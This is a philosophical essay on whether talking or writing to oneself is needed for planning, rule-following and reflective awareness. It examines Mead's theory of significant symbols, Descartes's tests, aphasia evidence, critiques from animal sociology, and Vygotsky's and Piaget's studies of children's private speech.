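# Reflexive Use of Symbols as a Criterion for Agency

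## The claim and the distinctions it needs

Reflexive use of symbols means producing a symbol that one also understands, so that it can guide one's own next act as it would guide another person's. People do this when they talk themselves through a recipe or leave themselves a reminder. Some philosophers and psychologists have argued that agency depends on it. The strongest form of the claim is that a creature or machine that addresses no symbols to itself cannot foresee what is coming or give itself instructions, and is not aware of what it is doing.

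The American philosopher George Herbert Mead (1863–1931) gave the claim its classic form in *Mind Self and Society*, a book of his lectures published in 1934. In one of his examples, a young squirrel born in summer starts hiding nuts without direction from other squirrels or any experience that could have taught it to. A provident man who stores grain gets the same result, but he pictures the situation to come and uses that picture to guide what he does. Mead thought people can do this because they can indicate the features of a situation to themselves as they would to someone else, mostly in words.

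If he was right, infants, most or all other animals and perhaps some brain-damaged adults lack a capacity that most people think they have, and a machine that writes notes to itself might conceivably have it. But it is hard to judge whether he was right before settling what the claim means. Its defenders have meant quite different things by "depends on" and have had different capacities in mind.

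### A note about coffee

A woman who has been sleeping badly writes "no coffee after four" on a slip of paper and leaves it by the kettle. At half past four the next day she pours a cup, reads the slip and puts the cup down. She has emitted a symbol, understood it and obeyed it. These usually happen together, so it takes some effort to see how much each one adds.

Emitting symbols takes very little ability, since a printer could produce the same slip, and so could a visitor who copied letters he could not read. The marks do add a trace that outlasts the evening. Such a trace is useful because, as the philosopher Peter Carruthers describes in *The cognitive functions of language* (2002), writing an idea down reduces the load on memory and gives the writer an object to reflect on later. But the trace is useful only to someone who can read it.

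Someone who understands the marks connects them with a kind of act at a kind of time. The woman takes the slip to rule out an espresso at half past four and a latte at six, though it mentions neither, and to permit tea. She also knows what a housemate would have to do to comply with it. Mead made this a condition for anything to count as language. In the words of *Mind Self and Society*, a speaker "has to affect himself as he affects others". If long training had instead made her put down whatever she was holding at the sight of yellow paper, she would still have put the cup on the counter, but a blank yellow slip would have had the same effect.

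She could also understand the slip perfectly and drink the coffee anyway. When she obeys it, the meaning of the words affects what she does, even though she still wants the coffee. Yesterday's decision has some authority for her today. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls commitments of this sort "self-governing policies". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry explains, such policies specify which desires an agent will treat as giving justifying reasons when she deliberates, and they help support her identity across time. Someone with a policy against late coffee may still want it, but she doesn't treat that desire as a reason to drink it. Much of the dispute is about whether anyone could hold such a policy without ever having put it into words.

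### Thin and thick agency

In a thin sense, agency is goal-directed control, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to reach some state or stay in it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the lower boundary by contrasting my raising an arm to reach for a book, which is an action, with someone lifting my wrist, which is something that happens to me. How far down the scale of life such control extends is partly a matter of definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2009 proposal by Barandiaran and colleagues on which even bacteria are "minimal" agents. A bacterium is a unified thing distinct from its surroundings, and it regulates its exchanges with them in a way that keeps it in existence, without needing to represent a goal. Barandiaran and colleagues also require that an agent maintain itself by metabolism, and they conclude that artificial systems do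 not yet qualify. Without that requirement, it is difficult to exclude thermostats.

An agent in the thick sense directs itself by reasons or rules that it grasps. The usual reference is Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article, which held that persons differ from other agents because they evaluate their own motives and typically form desires about their desires. For example, someone can want coffee and also want not to act on that desire.

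Much of the philosophy of action starts somewhere between these two, with intentional action, which a person performs for a reason. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, objects that this starting point makes it difficult to say anything positive about more elementary forms of agency. Other definitions start with simpler forms of agency but still require surprisingly advanced abilities. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), which is meant to cover both natural and artificial agents, locates the essence of agency in the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. This criterion requires a kind of foresight, but it doesn't require the models to be made of words.

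The claim about symbols is worth taking seriously only as a claim about thick agency. It is false of thin agency, which even bacteria have without using symbols, and Mead did not apply it there. He granted that animal conduct is purposive and that an animal acts, in a sense, with reference to a future. A dog that searches the garden for its ball is therefore not enough to refute him, because searching alone shows only thin agency. A critic would have to argue that the dog also does something that counts as thick agency.

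### Four capacities that come apart

Thick agency has several parts. One is planning, which means choosing a present act because of a represented future situation. The woman plans if she puts the cup down because she pictures herself awake at two in the morning. She can do this without following a rule, since she may be deciding only about this one cup. She can also follow the rule on the slip without thinking about the night ahead, for example if she has forgotten why she wrote it.

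Following a rule is different from behaving in a way that merely fits it. Someone who never drinks coffee after four because he dislikes it conforms to the rule on the slip without having heard of it, as does a vending machine that shuts off at four. A rule-follower grasps the rule and holds herself to it, and one sign of this is that she counts a late cup as a lapse. Immanuel Kant drew the underlying contrast in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), where he wrote that everything in nature works according to laws, but "Rational beings alone have the faculty of acting according to the conception of laws". (A more recent translation, in the teaching handout *Kant on the Will, Again* (2023), has "representation of laws".) A person who keeps a promise because she thinks that promises bind her acts on a law as she represents it, whereas a falling stone only conforms to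 one. Kant's sentence leaves open whether the representation has to be verbal. Assuming that it must be carries some risk, because learning a first language would then seem to require an earlier language in which to grasp its rules. *Some Reflections on Language Games* (Sellars, 1954) starts from this regress.

Reflective awareness is awareness of what one is doing or thinking as one's own doing or thinking. Mead illustrated its absence with a professor who starts to dress for dinner and finds himself in bed in his pajamas. Mead called each step of the undressing an intelligent step that controlled the man's conduct with reference to a later one, but the professor did not think about what he was doing. Evidently, much competent control of behavior does not require reflective awareness, even in a creature that has language and can reflect.

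Experience is also distinct from these. It is the presence of things to a subject, such as the bitterness of coffee or the pain of a burnt tongue, whether or not the subject reflects on it. The professor presumably felt the sheets. In *Sense of Agency*, Haggard (2026) draws a related distinction within action, separating the subjective experience of controlling what one does from the facts about who did what and from propositional judgements. In the kettle example, the woman put the cup down, it felt to her like her own doing, and she could judge that she had done it. The judgement is the most likely of the three to need something like a sentence.

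For this reason, showing that a creature has or lacks one capacity does not settle whether it has the others. Proof that a bird plans for tomorrow would not show whether it holds itself to any rule. A chess program looks many moves ahead, but this does not show that it experiences anything. An infant with colic is in pain whether or not it can plan. Confusing reflective awareness with experience is probably the most harmful mistake, because an argument that wordless creatures cannot think of their pain as their own can be mistaken for an argument that they feel none. The word "conscious" makes this mistake easy. Mead wrote that the response to a symbol "does and must involve consciousness", but his argument supports only consciousness of meanings, and a creature might lack that and still feel pain.

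### Four versions of the claim

Once we have specified the capacity, we still need to say how it is supposed to depend on symbols. The answers below differ enough that an observation that refutes one may not count against another.

| Version | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | Planning, rule-following or reflective awareness consists in using symbols reflexively | Someone exercises the capacity while using no symbols |
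| Developmental | A creature can acquire the capacity only through language, though it may later exercise it without language | A creature that has never had language has the capacity |
| Instrumental | Symbols extend capacities that exist without them | Performance is no worse without symbols, or the capacity is wholly absent until symbols arrive |
| Evidential | Language is the only good evidence, or the best, that another being has the capacity | Wordless behaviour reveals the capacity as reliably as speech does, or fluent speech turns up where the capacity is missing |

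On the constitutive version, the woman's resolution is the sentence on the slip, or a silent counterpart of it. On the developmental version, she could now make the resolution without words, but only because she grew up among people who talked to her. On the instrumental version, she could have made the resolution anyway, and the slip makes her more likely to remember it. The evidential version concerns her housemate, who without the slip could not easily tell whether she was following a rule or acting on a distaste.

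Evidence from aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, shows why the versions need separate tests. Carruthers describes a man studied by Rosemary Varley who can neither produce nor understand sentences and whose language consists of little more than nouns. He drives, manages the family finances and passes tests that require reasoning about other people's false beliefs. His case is a problem for a constitutive version that ties such reasoning to sentences, but not for the developmental version, because he had language for years before he lost it. He still communicates with single words and pantomime, so a defender of the constitutive version who counts mime as a symbol that one can address to oneself may reply that he has enough symbols. That reply is legitimate only if the defender says beforehand which symbols count.

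Findings on children have the opposite limitation. Children with more advanced language do better on false-belief tasks, but Carruthers argues that this shows at most that language is needed to acquire the ability. Children learn a great deal from being talked to, but this does not show that they use sentences to reason. Finding a planner who had never had any language would be much more damaging to the claim than either kind of evidence, because it would count against both the constitutive and the developmental versions.

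The constitutive version also comes in stronger and weaker forms. Some philosophers, including Donald Davidson, have held that thought requires language as a matter of conceptual necessity. Observation can hardly test this view, because its holder can always describe a clever animal as not really thinking. As Carruthers reconstructs it, Davidson's reasoning is that without linguistic behaviour nobody can interpret a creature as having a particular fine-grained thought, and therefore the creature has no such thought. This moves from the evidential version, about what an observer can establish, to the constitutive version, about what exists. The step works if having a thought is nothing more than being interpretable as having it. Someone who takes thoughts to be inner states that cause behaviour can accept the premise and reject the conclusion. Carruthers is a realist of this kind, though he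 assumes the position more than he argues for it.

Carruthers nonetheless defends a constitutive view of his own in *Modularity, language, and the flexibility of thought*, a reply to critics. He argues that natural-language sentences play a constitutive role in some human thought processes, where they combine the outputs of specialised mental systems. He offers this as a fact about how human minds happen to work, so an animal or machine that combined such outputs without language would not refute it.

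The instrumental version is the easiest to accept, and Carruthers expects most cognitive scientists to have no trouble with it. But it is too weak to supply a criterion, because if symbols only extend a capacity, a creature without symbols may still have that capacity to a lesser degree.

### What animals can test and what machines can test

Reflexive use of symbols might be necessary for thick agency, meaning that nothing can direct itself by reasons without it. Or it might be sufficient, meaning that anything that uses symbols in this way directs itself by reasons. Animals can provide evidence about necessity. An ape that planned without any symbols would show that planning does not require them, but it would not show what symbols are sufficient for. Talking machines are relevant to sufficiency, because a machine that used symbols reflexively without grasping any reason or rule would refute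 sufficiency but not necessity. The constitutive version, taken strictly, implies both necessity and sufficiency. The developmental version implies only that a creature must have had language at some point.

René Descartes applied the same two tests to animals and machines in the *Discourse on Method* of 1637. The web page *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* gives the passages in Massey's translation. The first test concerned language. Descartes allowed that a machine might utter words when touched, and might even cry out that it was being hurt, but he could not conceive that it would arrange words so variously as to respond to the meaning of whatever anyone said in its presence, as the dullest human being can. The second test concerned action. He held that reason is "a universal instrument", whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each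 act, so it would be bound to fail at some acts. A clock measures time better than any person does but has no mind, and Descartes thought the same of animals that outdo people at a few things.

Descartes's claim is evidential, since he offered flexible speech as a way to recognise reason. But it concerns speech to others, and an apt answer to a questioner does not show that the speaker could leave itself a note and act on it. His argument also relied on what he could conceive a machine doing. Language models, neural networks that learn to predict text, now give apt replies to most of what people say to them, so that part of his argument no longer holds. Anyone who wants to keep his conclusion about machines needs another reason for it.

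Such models also write chains of thought, text for their own use before they answer or act, which looks much like the slip by the kettle. They emit symbols that can affect what they do next, but it is harder to establish that they understand those symbols. A critic who denies that the model understands its own text cannot use the model as a counterexample to sufficiency, because it then fails the condition. If "understanding" already includes grasping a rule and knowing what one is doing, sufficiency is true by definition and no machine could be a counterexample. The test is therefore useful only if we define understanding without assuming the agency it is meant to establish. For example, we could check whether the system correctly applies "no coffee after four" to the espresso and the tea, which the note does not mention.

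## Mead's argument and its reception, from 1907

Mead tried to define understanding without presupposing a mind. On his account, someone understands a symbol when they are ready to respond to it as other people would and let that readiness guide what they do next. He wanted this definition to help explain how thinking creatures could have developed from creatures that merely reacted to one another. In *Reason and Animals*, Naragon (1987) contrasts him on this point with Descartes, who separated a spiritual self from a mechanical world. Mead took years to arrive at this account, and in 1907 he still distinguished people from other animals in a different way.

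### From hands to voices

In *Concerning Animal Perception*, Mead (1907) argued that other animals probably do not perceive things the way people perceive a stone or a loaf. His example was a chick that pecks at a foul-tasting cinnabar caterpillar, rejects it and afterwards leaves such caterpillars alone. Mead thought that the act of rejecting led the chick to discriminate the markings, which then set off rejection directly. He rejected the explanation that the chick remembers the taste, because it had pecked at the caterpillar simply as a moving object within reach, and a remembered taste attached to that stimulus would put it off everything that moved. A chick could learn this way without ever taking the marked caterpillar and the moving morsel to be the same thing.

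Mead thought an animal would need something like a hand to perceive things as solid objects. People see an apple as solid because they connect its look with how it would feel to handle, and a hand can feel an apple without eating it. Animals use beaks and paws mostly for feeding, fighting and walking. He left the question open for monkeys. He also held that anyone who perceives a thing treats it as a means to possible ends, which is already a kind of reasoning. On this view, a creature with suitable hands might reason without language. Mead later gave up that idea but still denied that other animals reason, so his confidence about animals predates the theory he later used to defend it. In 1907 he argued mainly from anatomy and reflection on human experience, with some support from other people's observations of chicks.

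Gillespie (2005), in *G.H. Mead*, traces the later theory to a problem in the philosopher John Dewey's work. In 1896 Dewey described a child reaching for a bright light. Such lights have sometimes been playthings and have sometimes burned the child, so the child is inclined both to reach and to draw back. Dewey thought consciousness arises out of this conflict. By 1910 Mead had decided that conflict was not enough, because the child might waver between reaching and withdrawing without being aware of either. He then turned to dealings with other people. A man's reaction to the weather doesn't affect it, so he does better to watch the sky than to watch himself. His reaction to another person does affect what that person does, which gives him a reason to become aware of his own attitudes. But having a reason to become aware of them doesn't explain how he does so. Gillespie points out that social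 insects get constant feedback from one another, yet do not appear to have minds.

### What the fighting dogs lack

Mead's explanation starts with a dog-fight. One dog gets ready to spring, the other sees this and shifts its position, and the shift makes the first dog change its approach. Mead called this a conversation of gestures. He took the idea of a gesture from the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt and used the word for the start of an act that another animal adjusts to. In *Mind, Self, and Society* he compares the dogs to boxers and fencers, who have to make most of their adjustments too fast to deliberate.

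An exchange of this kind already contains meaning in Mead's sense, which is a relation between a gesture, another animal's response to it, and the outcome the gesture is leading to. When a hen clucks and her chick responds as it would to food, the cluck means food for the chick. A fencer's parry is likewise an interpretation of his opponent's thrust. Neither case requires anyone to be aware of a meaning.

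Mead thought that animals have experiences but lack reflective awareness. In *A Behavioristic Account of the Significant Symbol*, Mead (1922) distinguished two senses of "consciousness". The first is the presence of objects in experience. A person who shuts his eyes is no longer conscious of what was in front of him, and a local anaesthetic removes an aching tooth from his experience. The second is awareness, which Mead identified with an inner conversation that only a creature with a self can hold. In *Mind Self and Society*, he applied this distinction to animals, calling their gestures unconscious in the sense that they are not self-conscious, while allowing that they involve feelings and sensations.

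When the first dog prepares to spring, its posture makes the second dog dodge but does not arouse any tendency to dodge in the first dog. According to Mead, the first dog's awareness of its own posture could only reinforce the spring. It can react once the second dog begins to dodge, but it cannot anticipate the dodge when choosing where to attack. Similarly, when a hen pecks at a worm and so points it out to her chicks, the peck has a meaning for the chicks and for anyone watching, but not for the hen.

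### How a gesture comes to mean something to its maker

Mead thought that animals could begin to overcome this limitation through sound. A dog cannot see its own snarl, and an actor needs a mirror to see his own expression, but anyone who makes a noise hears it much as others do. In *Mind, Self, and Society*, Mead imagines a sparrow in a cage next to a canary. When the sparrow happens to produce a note that the canary also uses, it hears a sound it already responds to, which strengthens the response. The sparrow gradually picks up parts of the canary's song without knowing it is imitating.

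Hearing oneself is not sufficient, though. A lion's roar frightens its prey without appreciably frightening the lion, and a parrot's words mean nothing to the parrot. Human speakers, by contrast, start to respond to what they say. Someone who asks a companion to fetch a chair also arouses in himself the tendency to fetch it, and if the companion is slow, he gets up and does it. Mead called a gesture a significant symbol when it arouses in its maker the beginnings of the response it arouses in others. He added that this response must in turn act as a stimulus that affects what the speaker does next.

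Gillespie argues that the definition requires the speaker to have both his own attitude and the other person's at the same time. His example is a footballer who calls "pass". For the caller, the word expresses a chance to get the ball, and for the player with the ball it means giving up a chance. Someone who understands the call grasps both sides. The definition is easy to misread as requiring only that speaker and hearer react alike. Two people who both flinch at a shout react alike, but that doesn't mean either of them knows what the shout meant.

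Mead called what the footballer does "taking the role of the other", and he thought children learn it in play. In *Mind Self and Society*, a child offers himself something and then buys it, or plays a policeman and arrests himself. He speaks in one character and answers in another. Organised games demand more, because a baseball player has to be ready for what everyone else on the field will do, and the rules of the game tie these expectations together. A child who can do this has taken on the attitude of the "generalized other", Mead's term for the group as a whole.

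Mead got from gestures to rules by way of shared attitudes. A dog will fight for its bone, but a man who calls something his property appeals to an attitude that everybody in his community takes, himself included. According to the *Behavioristic Account*, a child who has learned such attitudes is "speaking to himself and to others with the authority of the group". The theory explains fairly well why the child expects people to object if he takes their things, but it is less clear that it explains why they would be right to object.

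For Mead, thought is a conversation between the self and the generalized other. The thinker addresses himself in terms that anyone in his group could understand, and answers. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky developed a parallel theory. Mead partly agreed with the behaviourist John B. Watson, who held that thinking is vocalization, but thought Watson had left out the social process that gives words their meaning. Mead also objected to treating a symbol as merely a substitute stimulus.

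Mead illustrated the difference by comparing a man who finds a bear's footprint with the infant in a well-known conditioning experiment, who learned to fear a white rat because a loud noise sounded behind its head whenever the rat appeared. The infant fears the rat itself, while the man fears the bear and not the footprint, because he distinguishes the sign from what it indicates. This comparison suggests a test, though Mead did not propose one. If the man learns that the bear is dead, he should stop being afraid even though the footprint has not changed, but the infant would not immediately stop fearing the rat if the noise were switched off. An experimenter could look for the same difference in an animal, which suggests that it does not by definition depend on words.

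### Foresight at the edge of a chasm

Mead's squirrel hides nuts on impulse, and his provident man stores grain because he pictures the winter. In his theory of symbols, Mead explains this picture as responses that the man has begun but not carried out. When a hiker recognizes a fresh print as a bear's, his stomach sinks and he is inclined to run. If he is hunting bears, he is inclined to go on. Either way, he experiences the response before he performs it, and in this sense the future is present to him.

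He can do this because he can pick out what he is responding to. In *Mind Self and Society* Mead compares a detective office with a bloodhound. The bloodhound distinguishes odours far better than any detective, but it could not send another dog to look for a particular one. The detective office can describe the wanted man, so an officer who has never seen him knows which features should lead to an arrest. Mead thought that a person reasons by doing the same for himself, pointing out the features of a situation that call for one response or another.

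Mead's fullest example, in *Mind, Self, and Society*, is a man walking across country who comes to a chasm too wide to jump. He has been following the path without being aware of looking for it, but being stopped makes him sensitive to features he had not noticed. A dog in his place would also look for somewhere to cross, and would run to a narrow place if it saw one in the distance. But the man can notice that the sides of the chasm seem to be drawing together in one direction, and point this out to himself before any crossing comes into view. He may also see a tree that would serve as a bridge. Because he has symbols for both possibilities, he can keep both in mind and compare them before he moves. When he thinks "that is narrow, I can jump it", he is already prepared to jump.

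All this depends on what Mead called delayed reaction. If the man acted on his first impulse, he would have nothing to compare. While he waits, his nervous system starts several responses without completing them, and Mead described ideas that never lead to action as "simply what we do not do". Symbols keep these responses separate by attaching each one to the feature of the scene that prompts it. This let Mead explain why the man at the chasm deliberates, while a child with two conflicting impulses toward a flame may only waver.

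The comparison with the dog is less convincing than the description of the man. Mead wrote of the dog that "probably he would not be affected" by the gradual narrowing, but he cited no observations of dogs. Dogs respond to gradual change when they follow a strengthening scent, so gradualness alone cannot be the obstacle. In a footnote, Mead also described a similar episode without mentioning words, in which a walker pictures a narrower stretch of ditch, and the image redirects his impulse to go on, or he notices a board long enough to reach across. In his 1922 article, Mead wrote that when an animal checks its tendency to jump over a stream, the stream's width becomes separate for it from the stream's other features, though the width does not yet have significance for the animal. Even so, the dog at the chasm seems able to pick out the chasm's width, which is more than Mead's example allows.

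### The argument step by step

Some of these tensions may come from how the book was put together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead* entry notes that Mead never published a monograph. After his death, the philosopher Charles Morris compiled *Mind, Self, and Society* from a stenographic copy of Mead's 1927 course, students' notes and unpublished manuscripts. Some of the footnotes are dated 1924 and 1931. Morris warned that the result was "by no means a court record". He also called Mead a "social behaviorist", although, according to Gillespie, he admitted that Mead had never used the term. The 1922 article is a useful check because Mead published it himself. In it he defines the significant symbol and claims that animals' gestures are not significant to the animals that make them, but he does not mention the chasm.

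Put together from both sources, the argument about foresight runs roughly as follows.

1. To act with foresight is to have possible future responses present now and to let them help decide what one does.
2. To have several such responses present, a creature must hold back from acting and keep the responses apart.
3. It can keep them apart only by indicating to itself the features of the situation that call for each of them.
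4. To indicate a feature to itself, it needs a gesture that arouses in it the response that the gesture would arouse in others.
5. It can acquire such gestures only by taking the roles of others in communication with them.
6. No non-human animal has such gestures.

Mead concludes that no non-human animal acts with foresight. The account of foresight in his first step is reasonable but leaves a gap, because an animal might picture a single future and act on it without comparing alternatives, as the provident man appears to do when he stores his grain. That would still be planning, but the animal would not need to keep several responses apart. Mead could answer that real choice requires alternatives, but then his argument would cover only deliberation and not simpler kinds of planning.

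It is also hard to say when a future response is "present". Mead held that later phases of an act regularly influence earlier ones; someone walking over to a chair, for example, is already preparing to sit down. He concluded that purpose in behaviour is "not fundamentally nor necessarily conscious or psychical", and his example of a professor who went to bed by mistake shows how much a person can do without conscious purpose. Foresight must therefore involve more than the influence of a later phase on an earlier one, but Mead offered no way of detecting what else it involves apart from looking for symbols.

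The need for delay is plausible, but Mead credited the nervous system with much of what happens during it. In his account, the central nervous system lets an individual test possible ways of completing an act before carrying any of them out. Dogs also have central nervous systems, and Mead described the control of present behaviour by future consequences as characteristic of "the higher forms of life, and especially of human beings", which seems to include some other animals. If a brain can begin several responses and select among them, it is not obvious what symbols add. Mead would answer that the same brain mechanism enables people to take the attitude of others toward themselves, and that language organises its use. That may well be true, but it does not show that the mechanism works only when language organises it.

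I think the claim that a creature must indicate things to itself is the weakest point, because Mead let so many things count as symbols. He wrote that the gesture might be "vocal or otherwise", and he allowed that a person thinking about a chair might use its form, or the posture of someone sitting down, instead of a word. But if a mental image can be a symbol, a dog that pictures its ball under the hedge may have one, even though it cannot talk. Mead tried to prevent this by requiring that a symbol also serve the same purpose for other people, which a mental image doesn't do, whether it is a person's or a dog's. He must therefore either accept that the walker who pictures a narrower stretch of ditch is thinking without symbols or find another reason to exclude the dog.

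It is also unclear why a gesture that one addresses to oneself must have the same effect on others. Mead's reason was that a gesture is significant only if its meaning is shared. This is persuasive about communication, but a hermit could cut a mark into a tree to remind himself that its fruit made him ill, and the mark would guide him even if nobody else could read it. A follower of Mead might reply that the hermit learned to mark things by living among people. He probably did, but that supports only the developmental version of the claim.

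Mead's boxer raises the same issue. In *Mind, Self, and Society*, a boxer feints to draw his opponent's guard to one side. Mead says that the boxer also arouses the guarding movement in himself, and so knows where the opening will be. The boxer has foreseen his opponent's response and acted on it without using a word. Mead remarks elsewhere that most boxing is too quick for thought, but this does not remove the difficulty, because here he is describing a feint that has meaning for the man who makes it. The example is strong evidence against the view that foresight consists in talking to oneself, but not against the developmental version, since the boxer has presumably been able to talk since childhood.

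Morris raised a different objection in 1927. Taking the role of the other seems to require significant symbols, yet Mead explained significant symbols by role-taking. Gillespie answers that people often exchange positions in a shared activity. A child who has been the seeker in hide-and-seek already has the seeker's attitude, and can respond to himself in that attitude when he hides, without having to read anyone's mind. Players in a game exchange positions frequently and follow the same rules, and a call sounds much the same whoever makes it. Gillespie doubts, however, that this is enough to explain how the two attitudes become integrated.

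Gillespie's answer seems to break the circle, but it makes animals harder to exclude. Two dogs that take turns chasing each other also exchange positions. Mead knew that dogs at play hold back their bites, and he insisted only that they do not take on a definite role as a child does. Gillespie says that only human societies have extensive exchange of positions. That is a difference of degree, and it would have to be large to explain why people have symbols and dogs have none.

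Mead mostly asserted that animals lack significant symbols. He wrote that "we do not hold" that the squirrel pictures the future, and that nobody assumes a fighting dog is telling itself what its opponent will do. His one piece of support was that no one had found in animal behaviour any symbol or method of communication that could hold alternative responses in place. But this is evidence against foresight in animals only if foresight needs symbols, which is what he was trying to prove. Experiments on animal planning, which test for foresight directly, came much later.

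Mead usually wrote as if he held the constitutive version of the claim, but according to a more cautious footnote in the book, reason has to be carried on in language but is "not simply constituted by" it. This would make language necessary for reason but not sufficient. His examples of children fit a developmental claim better than either of these. He mentioned Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American author, who had recognised that she had no mind in the ordinary sense until she could communicate through symbols that she felt by touch. However, her testimony about the time before she had language relies on memories that she put into words afterwards.

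### Blumer and the companion animals

The sociologist Herbert Blumer did more than anyone to spread a version of Mead's theory. He coined the name "symbolic interactionism" in 1937 and presented Mead as the founder of the approach. In *Sociological Implications of the Thought of George Herbert Mead*, Blumer (1966) described human beings as constantly "making indications to" themselves, a process usually known as self-indication, though he called it self-interaction in this essay. He observed that being hungry is very different from being aware that one is hungry. A person who notes his hunger can decide to wait for dinner, or wonder whether he is only bored. Blumer concluded that people construct their actions rather than merely releasing them in response to needs or social pressures.

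He also distinguished two levels of interaction. In non-symbolic interaction, people respond directly to each other's gestures, as when someone reacts to a tone of voice without realising it. In symbolic interaction, they interpret the gesture first, as when someone takes a shaken fist as a sign of attack. People engage in both, so the distinction alone does not separate them from animals. Blumer closed by remarking that he had not tried to demonstrate the validity of Mead's analyses.

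Sociologists nevertheless came to treat the line between people and animals as settled. *The Social Psychology of George Mead* (1937), an early account of the theory, already reported that significant symbols occur only in man. In *George Herbert Mead on Humans and Other Animals*, Wilkie and McKinnon (2013) argue that Blumer made this worse by dropping Mead's interest in evolution and in comparisons with other species. They also describe how sociologists who studied people and their pets turned against Mead from the 1990s on.

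Alger and Alger objected in 1997 that an animal's lack of language does not rule out mental experience or consciousness. They borrowed the sociologist Randall Collins's idea of an interaction ritual, in which participants attend to the same thing and share a mood, and argued that such rituals need not involve talk. Clinton Sanders had found that people who live with dogs treat them as partners with thoughts and feelings, and that shared routines such as play give owners a sense of togetherness with the dog. Leslie Irvine argued in 2003 that making language the only vehicle of the self ignores other forms of communication. She later drew on research with infants and on the reactions of visitors to an animal shelter to propose that animals have a "core self" made up of agency, coherence, affectivity and history.

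Much of this criticism does not address what Mead denied, since he had already granted animals feelings and purposes. An owner's conviction that her dog understands her is also weak evidence about the dog, and Mead had warned that people attribute personalities to animals by talking to them. Irvine's concept of a core self challenges Mead more directly, because he held that there is no self without significant symbols. But he would probably have classed most of what she describes as experience and habit, which he distinguished from a self, and to that extent he and Irvine use "self" to mean different things.

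Colin Jerolmack, another sociologist in this field, gave an example that fits Mead's argument rather well. When he plays tug of war with his cat, both attend to the string and adjust to each other's pulls. Wilkie and McKinnon report his conclusion that the game works even if he and the cat have entirely different ideas of what they are doing. Mead's term "conversation of gestures" describes the game adequately. A Meadian can say the same of much affectionate and well-coordinated life with pets, since coordination does not show that an animal's gesture means the same to the animal as to its owner.

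Wilkie and McKinnon try to reconcile the two sides by arguing that Mead was inconsistent and that his examples support a difference of degree. They cite the sparrow, which he described as taking the role of the canary, and the hen, whose cluck has a meaning for her chick. The sparrow supports their case because Mead, though he denied that its notes were significant, conceded that the same type of process was at work in it as in human speech. The hen supports it less, because Mead attributed the response to the chick and said in 1922 that a hen indicates food to her chicks without intending to.

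If Mead's followers want to keep his line between people and animals, they should say in advance what an animal would have to do to cross it. Suppose a dog fetches its lead and drops it at its owner's feet. It may just have learned that doing this leads to a walk. But if it carried the lead round to where its owner could see it whenever her back was turned, but not when she was already watching, it would be adjusting its gesture to the response it expected from her. By Mead's standard, that would be some evidence that the gesture meant something to the dog.

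## Speech as control of one's own behaviour, from the 1920s

Mead used games, such as a child playing shop alone, to illustrate how children come to address themselves. In the 1920s psychologists began to record what young children say to themselves while they draw and play, and to ask whether this talk affects what they do. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought it did not. Vygotsky, in *Thinking and Speaking*, argued that children use it to control their own behaviour.

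### A blue pencil and a broken streetcar

Piaget sorted children's talk by its function. In socialised speech, a child asks for something, threatens someone or tells them something. In egocentric speech, which psychologists now call private speech, the child comments on what he is doing and often doesn't care whether anyone is listening. Private speech made up 44 to 47 per cent of the talk Piaget recorded from children in their seventh year, and he believed the share was considerably higher in younger children.

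Piaget took this as a sign that young children cannot yet adopt another person's point of view. On his account, thought begins as wishful fantasy and becomes logical only under long social pressure, with egocentric thought as a stage in between. In *The Language and Thought of the Child*, he called egocentric thought and intelligence "two different logics". He therefore held that the talk accompanying egocentric thought has no practical use, and that it dies away at seven or eight, when children start wanting to work together.

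Vygotsky set up similar sessions but added obstacles. A child about to draw would find that there was no paper, or no pencil of the colour he needed. The share of private speech was almost twice as high as in sessions without obstacles. One child who had no blue pencil told himself that he would draw with the red one and wet it so that it would darken and look blue.

Vygotsky's best-known example came from an accident during his experiments. A boy of five and a half was drawing a streetcar when his pencil point broke. He pressed harder, but left only a colourless groove in the paper. He muttered "It's broken", put the pencil aside and began to paint, in watercolours, a streetcar that had been in an accident. Vygotsky argued that the remark had plainly changed the drawing and so could not be a mere accompaniment to it.

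He also reported that private speech comes earlier in an activity as children get older. At first it marks the end or a turning point. Later it moves towards the middle and finally to the beginning, where the child says what he is going to do and then does it. Children's names for their drawings follow the same course. A small child draws something and then decides what it is, while an older one decides beforehand. Schoolchildren who met an obstacle often looked at the problem in silence and then solved it. When the experimenters asked what they had been thinking, their answers resembled what preschoolers say aloud.

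From this Vygotsky inferred that children first use speech to communicate with other people, then direct part of this speech to themselves, talking to themselves as they have been talking to others. Around the start of school, this private speech becomes silent inner speech. Piaget proposed the opposite order, with private thought coming first and becoming social later. Vygotsky's account is close to Mead's idea that a significant symbol affects its maker as it affects others, but it adds a timetable that observers can check. Later researchers found that private speech increases with age before it declines, which fits Vygotsky's account better than the steady decline Piaget expected.

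Vygotsky tested whether private speech develops from social speech by making it hard for others to hear or understand the children. If children talk to themselves because they ignore other people, they should talk at least as much in these conditions. If private speech has only just separated from social speech, they may still need to feel that someone understands them. He put children among companions who were deaf or spoke a foreign language, seated them apart from others, or drowned them out with loud noise. Private speech fell sharply in all these conditions, and most of the children stopped altogether when their companions could not understand them.

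This result is good evidence against Piaget's early explanation, but it also raises a problem for the view that children need private speech to direct themselves. A child who was using words to plan a drawing should have kept using them among foreigners. The unfamiliar companions may have made the children shy, or some children may have already begun to talk silently, but the experiment could not distinguish these possibilities.

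The missing pencils leave a similar gap. They show that difficulty makes children talk more, but not that talking helps them overcome the difficulty. Frustration could produce both the talk and the search for another pencil. The boy with the streetcar may have decided to change his picture before he spoke, in which case his words reported the decision. To find out whether the words do any work, an experimenter has to make some children speak and keep others silent, and then compare what they do. (An editor's note to *Thinking and Speaking* adds that the criticism hardly applies to Piaget's later theories.)

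Vygotsky did not think that all intelligence depends on private speech, even if such speech does direct behaviour. Drawing on Wolfgang Köhler's experiments with apes, he held that thought and speech have different roots and that an early form of intellect appears in animals without any relation to speech. In *The Child and his Behavior*, his colleague Alexander Luria defined intellect as planned, organised behaviour aimed at solving complex problems, and likewise wrote that primitive forms of it exist where speech is still absent. So neither man held the constitutive version of the claim for planning in general.

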